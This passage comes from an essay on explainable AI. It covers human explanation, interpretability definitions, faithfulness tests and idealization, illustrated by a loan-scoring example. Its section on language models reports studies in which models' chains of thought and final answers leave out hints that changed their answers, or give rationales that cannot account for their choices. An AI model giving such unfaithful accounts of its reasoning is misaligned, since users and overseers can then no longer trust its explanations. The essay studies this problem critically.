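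| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 86 | No definition; deployers must be able to interpret outputs, and affected people can demand explanations | The deployer (Article 13) and the affected person (Article 86) | The deployer uses the output appropriately; the person learns the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Mechanistic interpretability | A person can understand the algorithm that a network has learned | Researchers and engineers | The algorithm correctly predicts the effects of interventions, through a mapping simple enough to be informative |
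| Engineering, in Casper's broad sense (*EIS II*) | Any method that helps to predict or describe something new about a system | Nobody in particular | Engineers build, repair or use the system better |

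## What people need from an explanation

Most of these fields want people to understand the system, but their definitions give little guidance on what would help them understand it. Psychologists and philosophers have studied this for longer than computer scientists have. Miller surveyed more than 250 of their publications and concluded mainly that the explanations people give each other are contrastive, selected, causal more than statistical, and social. He argues that most researchers in explainable AI don't know this work and rely on their own sense of what a good explanation is. That is risky, because the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what a lay person will find useful.

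Much of his evidence concerns everyday events such as accidents and exam results. It shows what listeners expect from an explanation, which may differ from what helps them understand a machine.

### Why this and not that

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

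The applicant at (3,1) could have several foils in mind. Suppose he is comparing himself with his neighbour, who is also in band 3 but has a clean record and got the loan. "You missed a payment and he didn't" is then a good explanation, and "Your income was too low" is a bad one, because the neighbour earns no more. If he is comparing himself with his sister, who got the loan in band 4 after missing a payment, the good explanation is his lower income, since they both missed a payment. His income and his missed payment both caused the refusal, but each explains only one of these differences.

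The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) turned this into a rule that the explainer should cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. The explainer can then ignore everything the two cases share. But people often just ask "Why?" without giving a foil. Miller adopts the psychologist Denis Hilton's suggestion to compare the case with a normal one. This works better than reading the question as "Why did you refuse me and not approve me?", because Lipton showed that a full answer to that question would have to give every cause. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 applicants had a clean record, so the officer could reasonably compare this man with someone in band 3 who had never missed a payment.

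Experimental evidence supports this account. Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some people to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a category. People who described the robots mentioned more features overall, while those who explained their category focused on the features that distinguished it from another.

Not everyone accepts that all why-questions have a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber argue that people who are merely curious may want an unbroken chain of causes. An auditor who asks how the lender reached its decision probably wants the whole calculation. People may also ask for explanations that aren't the easiest for them to understand. Miller reports that users of one kind of software often asked "Why not?" But *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), cites evidence that people can find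 it easier to understand why a system did something than why it didn't do something else.

Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980), a well-known philosophical version of the contrastive view, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. A why-question has three parts: a topic, which is the fact to be explained; a contrast class, which is the set of alternatives; and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason counts as an answer. If the applicant wants to know how the refusal came about, "The missed payment took three points off your score" is a good answer, but if he wants to know what the penalty is for, "The bank is trying to avoid bad debts" is better. On this view, whether an explanation is good depends on the context in which somebody asks for it.

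Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation, so almost anything could explain anything. If the applicant believes in astrology, his date of birth could count as an explanation of the refusal. For a machine-learning model, relevance has a natural limit. Whatever question the listener chooses, a factor can explain an output only if the output depends on it.

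### Which causes to mention

Explanations are selective because complete ones would be unmanageable. Hilton diagrammed the causes in a story about a fatal car accident. The story was only a few paragraphs long, but the diagram contained over 20 events and 30 causes. It came from an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, in which Mr Jones goes through a yellow light and a truck hits his car. In one version he takes an unusual route home, and in another he leaves work early. Participants completed a sentence beginning "If only", and they tended to mentally undo whichever of the two was unusual. Those asked to think as relatives of the truck driver more often undid something the driver had done.

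People favour abnormal causes, and which causes they choose depends on their point of view. Miller gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. The explosion needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals are the better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch. Similarly, a lender explains a refusal better with "You missed a payment, which most applicants haven't" than with "We refused you because you applied", which is true of every refusal.

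Chockler and Halpern proposed a way to measure how responsible each cause is for an outcome:

responsibility = 1 / (*N* + 1)

*N* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. At (3,1), both causes have a responsibility of 1, since changing either one would have reversed the refusal. At (1,1), the responsibility of income is again 1, but that of the missed payment is 1/2, because it would matter only if his income were higher. At (1,2), both have a responsibility of 1/2.

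Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested a version of this measure on teams who had to count the triangles in an image. It was better at predicting how people divided responsibility for the result than a measure based on the error in each player's count. But it gives both causes the same score at (3,1), so the officer would still need to know the foil, or what is normal, to choose between them. A lender could exploit the tie by always citing whichever cause puts the blame on the applicant.

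### Causes before statistics

Miller concludes that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying as explanations unless they come with a cause. For example, a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. She would prefer to know why most of them did, and would most like to know what went wrong in her own paper.

Among the 100 applicants in the earlier example, 16 had missed one payment, and the lender refused 12 of them. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant at (3,1), "We refuse three in four applicants with one missed payment," but that wouldn't explain why he was refused when four others with one missed payment were not. A better explanation is "The missed payment took three points off, and you fell one point short," because it gives the reason for his own refusal.

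Statistics become more useful when someone asks about the rule instead of the decision. If the applicant asks why the lender penalises missed payments, the natural answer is that people who miss payments more often fail to repay. Palacio and colleagues likewise hold that causes are fundamental to explanation but not indispensable, since some of the questions an explanation should answer aren't about causes.

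### Explanation as a conversation

Hilton describes explaining as a conversation in which one person closes a gap in another's knowledge. It should therefore follow the rules the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative conversation: say only what you have grounds to believe, say as much as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear.

Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people adapt their explanations in this way. Participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a fight at school. They then explained the assault to another person, who supposedly knew about George's character, the circumstances of the fight, or neither. They chose causes they thought the listener didn't already know.

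The applicant and the loan officer needed different explanations because they were missing different information. The applicant didn't know that the missed payment had made the difference, so "Without it you would have got the loan" was a good explanation for him. The loan officer already knew his record and had still expected an approval, so she needed the explanation "With one missed payment, an applicant has to be in band 4." She heard only the explanation meant for him, and formed a new rule that was wrong about (4,1).

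Irrelevant details can also mislead people. Tetlock and Boettger told participants that a student named David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. When they added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme in both directions. In a later study, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts had been picked at random, which suggests people normally assume whatever someone tells them is relevant. A refusal letter that listed the applicant's postcode and years at his address beside the missed payment could make the missed payment seem less important, even if every entry was correct.

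One message can't answer every question a person might ask next. The applicant may change the foil, ask for more detail, ask what would happen if his income rose, or disagree. Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022), in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, distinguish disputes about the features of a case ("I paid on time") from disputes about their relevance ("Why should a payment three days late matter?"). They criticise a loan-underwriting display that showed which rules each application had passed or failed, because it was unclear whether a user could ask what would happen if the applicant fixed a problem. Their model is a conceptual proposal, so it describes what a conversation should allow but doesn't show how much people gain from it.

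Phillips and colleagues classify explanations by how much interaction they permit. A declarative explanation answers one fixed question, a one-way interaction lets the person choose the question, and a two-way interaction lets the system ask questions as well. In 2021 they knew of no system that allowed two-way interaction. Chatbots now do, though a fluent answer may still be wrong about how the model reached its decision.

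### The pull of simple and broad explanations

People also like explanations that cite few causes and cover many facts. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who had gained weight and felt tired and nauseous. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant, which would account for all three symptoms, to the explanation that she had stopped exercising and caught both mononucleosis and a stomach virus.

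The psychologist Tania Lombrozo pointed out that this might have nothing to do with simplicity. The participants didn't know how common each cause was. If they assumed that all four were equally common, say 1 in 10, and that the other three were independent, a pregnancy would be 100 times as likely as all three other causes occurring together (1/10 against 1/1,000).

She therefore ran experiments in which the simpler explanation could be the less likely one. A patient had several symptoms, which could come from one disease or from several. In some versions, she gave figures for how common the diseases were, chosen so that the combination was more likely. For example, suppose one disease affects 1 person in 1,000, while two others affect 1 in 20 each. The chance of having both common diseases is 1 in 400, so the pair is two and a half times as likely as the single rare disease.

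Without such figures, participants chose the simple explanation. With them, participants still preferred it, though less strongly, and chose the combination only when it was much more likely. The preference weakened again when Lombrozo gave the probability of the combination directly, so difficulty with the arithmetic may partly explain it. She also found, in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007), that people who chose a simple but unlikely explanation could then overestimate how common its cause was.

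"The lender turns down anybody who has missed a payment" appeals to both preferences because it has one cause and covers eight of the 12 cases, but it is false about (4,1). The officer's sentence to the applicant is just as simple, and it is true because it covers only him. Explaining can encourage people to overgeneralise. Williams and colleagues had one group explain categories as they learned them, while another group thought aloud. The explainers did better on items that fitted the pattern and worse on exceptions.

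The preference for fewer causes also has limits. When Leddo and colleagues asked why Fred went to a restaurant, people rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as more likely than either reason alone, even though a combination can't be more likely than one of its parts. Participants in a study by Fürnkranz and colleagues also preferred longer rules in two of four domains. So a designer can't assume that people will find the shortest explanation most convincing, or that the explanation they find most convincing is the most probable.

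### Seeing what follows

Another philosopher of science, Henk de Regt, calls a theory intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. She would need an equation only to calculate the size of the increase.

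De Regt was writing about scientists, but his criterion also applies to the loan. "Each missed payment cancels out a band and a half of income" is a good explanation of the refusal at (3,1), because the applicant can see that a higher income would help and that another missed payment would move him further from approval. A printed table of the 12 decisions meets Merry and colleagues' requirement that an explanation let someone reproduce the results, but it is worse by De Regt's standard because the applicant could look up any case without noticing the trade-off between income and missed payments. Whether an explanation meets this standard also depends on the listener's skills, so a statistician may find a model intelligible when an applicant doesn't.

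### Virtues for explanations of neural networks

Two research teams examined how neural networks carry out the same algorithmic task, and each produced an explanation that looked valid. The mechanisms they described were inconsistent with each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this case to argue that mechanistic interpretability needs criteria for choosing between explanations. They take these from the philosophy of science and call them explanatory virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. For an explanation *E*, the main ones are:

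- *Accuracy* is P(data | *E*), the probability that *E* gives to the data researchers already had. *Fruitfulness* is the same probability for data that they didn't have when they devised it.
- *Co-explanation* is how much better *E* accounts for the data together than one by one, or log[P(all the data | *E*) / product of P(each item | *E*)]. *Unification* is the average of this quantity over the data that might have turned up.
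- *Simplicity* can mean the number of entities that *E* mentions, its length given some background theory, or the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These versions may rank two explanations differently.
- *Hard to vary*, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, means that no small edit to *E* would increase log(accuracy) − complexity.
- *Lawfulness* means that *E* appeals to general principles about neural networks.

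They also require explanations to be consistent and falsifiable.

Co-explanation is the least familiar of these. Suppose a fault makes the lender's system either approve everybody or refuse everybody each day, with equal probability. Two people who apply on the same day each have a 1/2 probability of being refused. Because the fault gives both the same decision, the probability that both are refused is also 1/2, compared with 1/4 if the refusals were unrelated. The ratio of 1/2 to 1/4 is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the fault has one bit of co-explanation.

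The lender's formula and the table of 12 decisions are equally accurate, but the formula is more fruitful. If the lender added a fifth income band and kept using the same formula, the formula would correctly predict an approval at (5,2), where the score is 10 − 6 = 4, while the table would give no prediction.

The rule "approve anyone in band 2 or higher with no missed payments" is not hard to vary. Suppose an explanation gives a probability of 95% to each decision it predicts. Among the 100 applicants, the rule is wrong about the four at (4,1). Adding an exception for them raises the probability of each of those decisions from 5% to 95%, a gain of log₂(19), or about 4.2 bits, per decision and 17 bits in total. Specifying which of the 12 kinds of applicant the exception covers takes only about 3.6 bits (log₂ 12), so the exception improves the rule. "We judged your application on its overall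 merits" is worse because it would fit any decision, so the applicant at (3,1) could never show it to be false.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general laws. They see promise in compact proofs, which use an account of a network's mechanism to prove a bound on its performance. A better understanding of the mechanism should allow a shorter proof.

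Simplicity may not indicate truth here, because training selects a network for its performance and nothing guarantees that the mechanism will be tidy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply in effect that networks which generalise must have compressed what they learned, so a good explanation should find regularities to exploit. That seems reasonable for networks that do well on new data, but less so for ones that have memorised their training examples. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still weigh simplicity against accuracy, whereas many of Lombrozo's participants chose the simpler explanation even when the other was more likely on the figures given. The virtues Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe also don't depend on the listener, except that the length of an explanation depends on the background theory. If we take that theory to be what the listener already knows, an explanation that is short for an engineer may be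 long for an applicant.

### Simplicity against completeness

Gilpin and colleagues treated comprehensibility and completeness as competing goals, and an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues shows what people lose when one is given up. Participants received song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (how correct they were) and completeness (how many of the underlying causes they included). Explanations that were both sound and complete produced the best mental models but took the most effort relative to their benefit. Complete but unsound explanations reduced trust, but they improved mental models more than sound but incomplete ones did. People liked the sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification.

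For the applicant at (3,1), "The missed payment took three points off" is a sound but incomplete explanation, while "Income and missed payments count equally" is complete but unsound. He would learn from the second that both factors matter, and might then predict other decisions better, but he would be wrong about their relative weights. Kulesza and colleagues drew three principles from this work: be sound, be complete, and don't overwhelm, the last of which conflicts with the first two.

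How to settle the conflict depends on what the listener has to do. Phillips and colleagues cite the alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which leaves out nearly everything about the tornado so that people can act at once. An engineer debugging a system can spend hours on a long report. When the need isn't known in advance, the obvious compromise is to let people ask for more detail, as Gilpin and colleagues suggest. Even then, Miller warns against explaining every decision, because people need fewer explanations as they learn how a system behaves.

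A worse conflict arises when the explainer wants something from the listener. Miller suggests that when the goal is to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better than the true cause. This might suit the explainer, but the listener asked to understand the decision. The applicant who believes the lender turns down everyone with a missed payment may well trust the lender more, but not reapply when he reaches band 4.

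### Two checklists and two definitions

Phillips and colleagues reduce the requirements to four principles:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. "Your score was 3" would do, since this principle sets no standard of quality.
- *Meaningful*: the intended recipient understands the explanation. "Your score was 3" fails unless he knows what the score is and that he needed 4.
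- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects why or how the system produced the output. "We turn down anybody who has missed a payment" is meaningful but fails this one.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough. The formula would give a score to someone with three missed payments, though the lender built it for two at most. The system should decline to decide that case.

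They also asked whether people meet these principles, and found that people do poorly. Jurors often misunderstand forensic scientists' explanations, and in studies of "choice blindness", people gave reasons for choices they had never made. Miller's findings show how to make an explanation feel natural, but a machine that faithfully copied human habits would also give reasons for choices it had never made.

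Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) give a longer checklist of 12 properties of a good explanation in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They used it to review more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods at major AI conferences over seven years. A third of the papers relied only on anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing-looking examples, and only a fifth included tests with users.

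The two lists overlap, but NIST's principles cover the whole system, including whether it should answer at all, while Nauta and colleagues break down the quality of the explanation. The last column of the table shows which definition of interpretability supports each requirement.

| Requirement | NIST principle | Properties in Nauta and colleagues' list | Definition that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
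| The listener can understand it and use it | Meaningful | Context (relevance to the user), composition (format) | Explanation-centred |
| It is short and uses simple terms | Meaningful, for some audiences | Compactness, covariate complexity (how complex its features are) | Explanation-centred |
| It separates this outcome from others | None | Contrastivity | Both |
| The listener can question or adjust it | None, though NIST discusses interaction | Controllability | Both |
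| It covers much of what the model does | Explanation accuracy, in part | Completeness | Mental-model |
| Similar cases get similar explanations, and repeated runs agree | None | Continuity, consistency | Mental-model |
| It shows where the system is unsure or out of its depth | Knowledge limits | Confidence | Mental-model |
| It is true to the model | Explanation accuracy | Correctness | Mental-model for outputs; disputed for the process behind them |
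| It fits what the listener believes about the world | None | Coherence | Neither |

Both definitions support contrastive explanations, because the foil, the alternative outcome a person asks about, is often what her mental model led her to expect. In those cases, answering her question also corrects her mental model. Only the definition based on understandable terms supports selective and brief explanations. They make one decision easier to understand, but a single well-chosen cause left the officer with a wrong rule. Breadth is a requirement only of the mental-model definition, since a person must understand more than one refusal for her mental model to match the system over all 12 cases.

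Whether an explanation must give causes, as Miller prefers, also depends on the definition. Biran and Cotton's definition requires the observer to understand the cause of a decision. Under the mental-model definition, it would be enough for the officer to predict every decision from a correlation, at least until the lender changed its model or its applicants.

People are more willing to accept an explanation that fits their prior beliefs, and Miller lists this coherence among their main criteria for judging explanations. But neither definition gives a reason to require it, as the doctor's disagreement with the pneumonia model showed. If the applicant at (3,1) is sure that one late payment never hurts anybody, the explanation that best fits his beliefs will leave out the late payment, which is why he was denied the loan.

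## Whether an explanation must be true to the model

The officer could easily give him such an explanation by saying, "We refused you because your income was too low." This leaves out the missed payment but sounds right, because people know that banks look at income. It is also partly true, since an applicant in band 4 with the same record would have got the loan. But he wouldn't learn from it that his income was high enough for anyone with a clean record.

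Neither definition of interpretability clearly rules this explanation out. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition requires terms that a person understands, and this explanation uses only such terms. The mental-model definition requires the model to match what a person expects. Suppose one branch handles only applicants with exactly one missed payment, and a clerk there believes that the lender considers only income and approves applicants in band 4. He will predict every decision at his branch correctly. His rule is wrong in three of the 12 cases, but he never sees those three.

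Many philosophers of science think that good explanations often distort what they explain. If they are right, strictly requiring explanations to be faithful to the model would exclude useful explanations along with false ones.

### Why people can't judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility and argue that researchers should never test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation is good. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so people's ratings measure only how convincing it is.

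They also reject the more practical test of whether explanations help people do a task better. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights more and so make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

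The test therefore has to examine the model itself. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, existing tests rely on three assumptions, whose validity they leave open:

- *Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.* A method that explains two identically behaving models differently is then unfaithful.
- *A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.* A method is then unfaithful if it gives very different explanations for two nearly identical cases with the same outcome.
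- *Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.* Researchers can then erase the parts that an explanation treats as important, which should change the output, or the unimportant parts, which should not.

The first assumption is doubtful, because a network that had memorised the lender's approvals would match the formula without doing the same calculation. The erasure test is more useful here. Erasing the missed payment at (3,1) turns the refusal into an approval, so an explanation that marks that payment as unimportant fails the test.

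Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models that Rudin would call inherently interpretable. Researchers once put attention mechanisms in this class. An attention mechanism is a part of a neural network that weights some words more heavily than others, and the weights looked like an explanation of the model's output. Later experiments cast doubt on whether this explanation was faithful to the model.

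However, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness rather than demand perfect faithfulness, which they call a "unicorn". An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Critics can nearly always find such an input and declare the method unfaithful, but this doesn't help anyone decide whether to use it. Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring faithfulness either for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input. For example, the rule "approve anyone in band 2 or higher with no missed payments" fails only in band 4, so the lender could safely give it to applicants in the lower three bands as a guide to its decisions.

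### The case for useful distortions

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, goes further and argues that unfaithfulness can help people understand. He is answering what he calls the rationalization objection. Critics such as Rudin point out that LIME builds a simple model that computes something different from the original and sometimes gives a different output. They conclude that LIME offers only a rationalization, which gives people little understanding.

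Fleisher accepts both facts but argues that the conclusion doesn't follow, because scientific models have the same two defects. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature (*R* is a constant). It treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract each other, which isn't true of any real molecules, and its predictions are poor at high pressure. Students still learn something about gases from it, even though a more accurate equation exists.

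His second example is a model that departs further from reality. Vampire bats share blood with bats that have failed to feed, and biologists explain this with a model in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which removes chance events that would obscure the benefit of returning favours.

Fleisher calls such deliberate misrepresentations idealizations and gives three signs that distinguish them from plain mistakes. Idealizations make a model simple enough to grasp, show which factors make no difference, and direct attention to the causal pattern that interests the user. He finds all three signs in LIME. Its linear model is simple, gives unimportant inputs a weight of zero, and covers only small changes to the case, the ones an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

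Fleisher admits that the signs are not proof, since anyone can invent a simple model that is obviously false. He also concedes that LIME and SHAP may produce different explanations for the same decision, and that successful uses may be rare now. Some philosophers would object that all the understanding comes from the true parts of an idealized model, and that the false parts only make it convenient. Fleisher's argument therefore shows that some unfaithful explanations can be good, but not which ones.

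### When a simplification becomes a falsehood

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) looks for a way to tell harmless simplifications from harmful ones. She contrasts the gas law, which ignores forces that hardly affect the result under ordinary conditions, with a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021 to measure the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This distorted the result by putting too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the assumption.

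She takes a test for this from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Let *b* be the black box, *X* the full input, and *Y* any set of factors that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The explanation passes if

*b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*)

for every such *Y*, which means that removing those factors leaves the decision unchanged. The lender's formula always needs a number of missed payments, so in this case we can "remove" them by substituting a clean record.

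"Your income was too low" implies that missed payments made no difference. At (3,1), removing the missed payment reverses the refusal, so the explanation fails. At (1,1), the lender would refuse even without the missed payment, so the explanation passes. It passes for all three kinds of refused applicant in band 1 and fails for the other five. Because the same sentence can be a fair simplification for one applicant and false for another, the lender has to check it for each decision.

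Sullivan considers two other tests. One requires the explanation to give the same output as the black box on every input. The simple rule about clean records fails this test because its output differs on (4,1). The other test requires only that the explanation and the black box agree with some minimum probability. That may be enough for an engineer looking for bugs, but a user may want the actual reason for a decision rather than the most probable one.

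She finds that LIME and SHAP fall short of these standards. She cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with the black box about 85% of the time and LIME often did worse. She also cites work by Slack and colleagues, who built models for which both methods produced explanations that hid the most important input. This evidence is indirect, because she knew of no experiment that had applied the removal test itself.

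The audience also matters. Physicists know when the gas law stops working, but a rejected loan applicant does not know where the explanation he receives has been simplified. Even Fleisher, discussing an applicant who is told that his income was too low, says that the lender respects his right to an explanation only if income really drove the decision.

### Image explanations that barely depended on the model

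Researchers had good reason to worry about convincing explanations, because some popular ones depended very little on the model they were supposed to explain. Adebayo and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) tested several kinds of saliency map, the highlighted images that Lipton had warned about. They replaced the neural network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change drastically. They also compared maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks trained on images with shuffled labels.

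Some methods passed, including the simplest, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation, a widely used method, changed little when the upper layers were random. They still showed clear outlines of the object, much as an edge detector would. A viewer who saw the outline of a bird might conclude that the network had recognised the bird by its shape, but the method would have drawn nearly the same outline for a network that could recognise nothing. Failing these checks is strong evidence that a map is not faithful, though passing them doesn't establish that it is.

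People may not notice that an explanation is unfaithful to the model. In *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, Sevastjanova and El-Assady cite experiments in which even random heatmaps increased people's trust in a model's predictions. They regard an unfaithful explanation as most dangerous when the user accepts it and changes her mental model to fit. A sceptical user learns nothing from it but doesn't acquire a false belief.

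### Reasons that language models give

Many language models write a chain of thought, a text that works towards the answer step by step, and they can also explain their answers when asked. These texts are usually fluent and easy to follow, so they are plausible almost by default.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed early on that a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. In one experiment, they ordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose A on new questions too, and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the pattern. Across 13 tasks, biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

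Later studies used hints the same way. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download) and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. When a model switched to that answer, Young checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

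Five of the hints were pieces of text, and they changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young judged these cases in two ways. In the first, a language model assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second accepted any chain of thought that contained certain key phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by key phrases and panel |
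|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Individual models' scores from the single judge ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement and possibly an updated model. The two methods also give very different figures for the professor hint, perhaps because a chain of thought can mention the professor without giving his opinion as the reason for the answer. Young did not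 check either method against human labels, so the percentages are rough, but on both methods a substantial share of the reasoning left out something that had changed the answer.

The omission is more common in final answers, which are what users normally read. A cruder keyword count found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also covers 12 open-weight models and may not be independent evidence. It reports that, of 10,506 cases where the hint influenced the model, 55.4% acknowledged the hint only in the chain of thought and 11.8% acknowledged it nowhere. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a user who sees only the answer does not learn about the hint.

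*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a missing mention of the hint doesn't prove unfaithfulness. A chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, the paper argues, and can mention it in a final check even if it had no influence. This is a fair criticism of counting mentions. Explanations are selective, and the officer's sentence about the missed payment was true although it left out income. But in these experiments the hint changed the answer. If the stated reasons are supposed to account for the answer without the hint, they fail the removal test, just as "your income was too low" does at (3,1).

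A model can also give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that this undermines existing faithfulness tests, which often treat a single run as decisive. Young reduced the randomness by fixing the models' settings, but asked each question without a hint only once, so chance may account for some of the switches.

Unfaithful reasoning can also appear without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked at answers that models had reached through clearly illogical steps, and asked the models in a separate conversation to check the reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 of its answers in which people had confirmed such an error. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of these errors, but Claude also flagged 40 of its other 56 answers, so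 the result is weak evidence that it knew which steps were bad.

### Evidence in favour of self-explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, think hint experiments will become less informative as models improve, because fewer hints will mislead them. They assume that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in no more than about two features, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it.

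Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations improved predictions for every model, with gains from 11% to 37%. The gain was smallest on moral dilemmas (6%) and largest on diabetes diagnosis (43%).

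An explanation might help with prediction just because it is sensible, even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the substitutes produced roughly nine tenths of the gain, so an outsider who had seen only the question and the answer could supply most of what made the explanations useful for prediction.

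About 6% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men. The principle was a reasonable one, but it can't have determined both choices.

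*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also reports encouraging results from asking models what change to an input would alter their answer, then testing that change. Larger models succeeded more often, and the words they changed overlapped more with those that people gave as reasons. Plausibility and faithfulness increased together with model size, but this doesn't make either a safe guide to the other in a particular case.

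The two lines of research are compatible because a model's explanations can be informative on average and still leave out the decisive factor in some cases. Mayne and colleagues warn that their average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case, and that they tested models with no clear incentive to hide their reasons. Their measure also concerns predictions of what a model will do, and a false account of how the model works can still produce correct predictions.

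### What each definition has to add

The explanation-centred definition needs an explicit requirement of faithfulness, like NIST's principle of explanation accuracy. Palacio and colleagues require explanations to state facts about the model, which excludes invented reasons but not a misleading choice of true ones. "Your income gave you only six points" is true, but it hides the missed payment as well as an invented reason would. The definition must therefore also require that nothing the explanation treats as irrelevant would have changed the outcome, and that the person knows which cases the explanation covers.

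Requiring an explanation to be faithful to the model makes interpretability harder to establish, because someone with access to the model has to test the explanation, in addition to asking the applicant whether he understands it. Some large models may have no explanation that is both faithful enough and simple enough for a given person, and under the amended definition those models are not interpretable to that person. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how much is enough, and a bank will probably accept less than its applicants would.

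The mental-model definition doesn't mention truth, but it can still exclude many false explanations if the test covers enough cases. The clerk who believes that only income matters would reveal his mistake when asked to predict decisions for applicants with clean records. To cover enough cases, however, researchers have to test people on ones they seldom meet, including altered cases that may never occur.

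Even a perfect score over all 12 cases would not show that a person is right about how the model works, since she might have memorised the answers. To rule out a wrong mental model, the definition would have to require comparing hers with the model's internal process, using interventions like those in mechanistic interpretability. An engineer who has to repair the model needs that comparison. But the requirement would also make a system uninterpretable to a loan officer who is wrong about how it works, even though she can predict every decision it makes.

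## Whether the person or the machine should change

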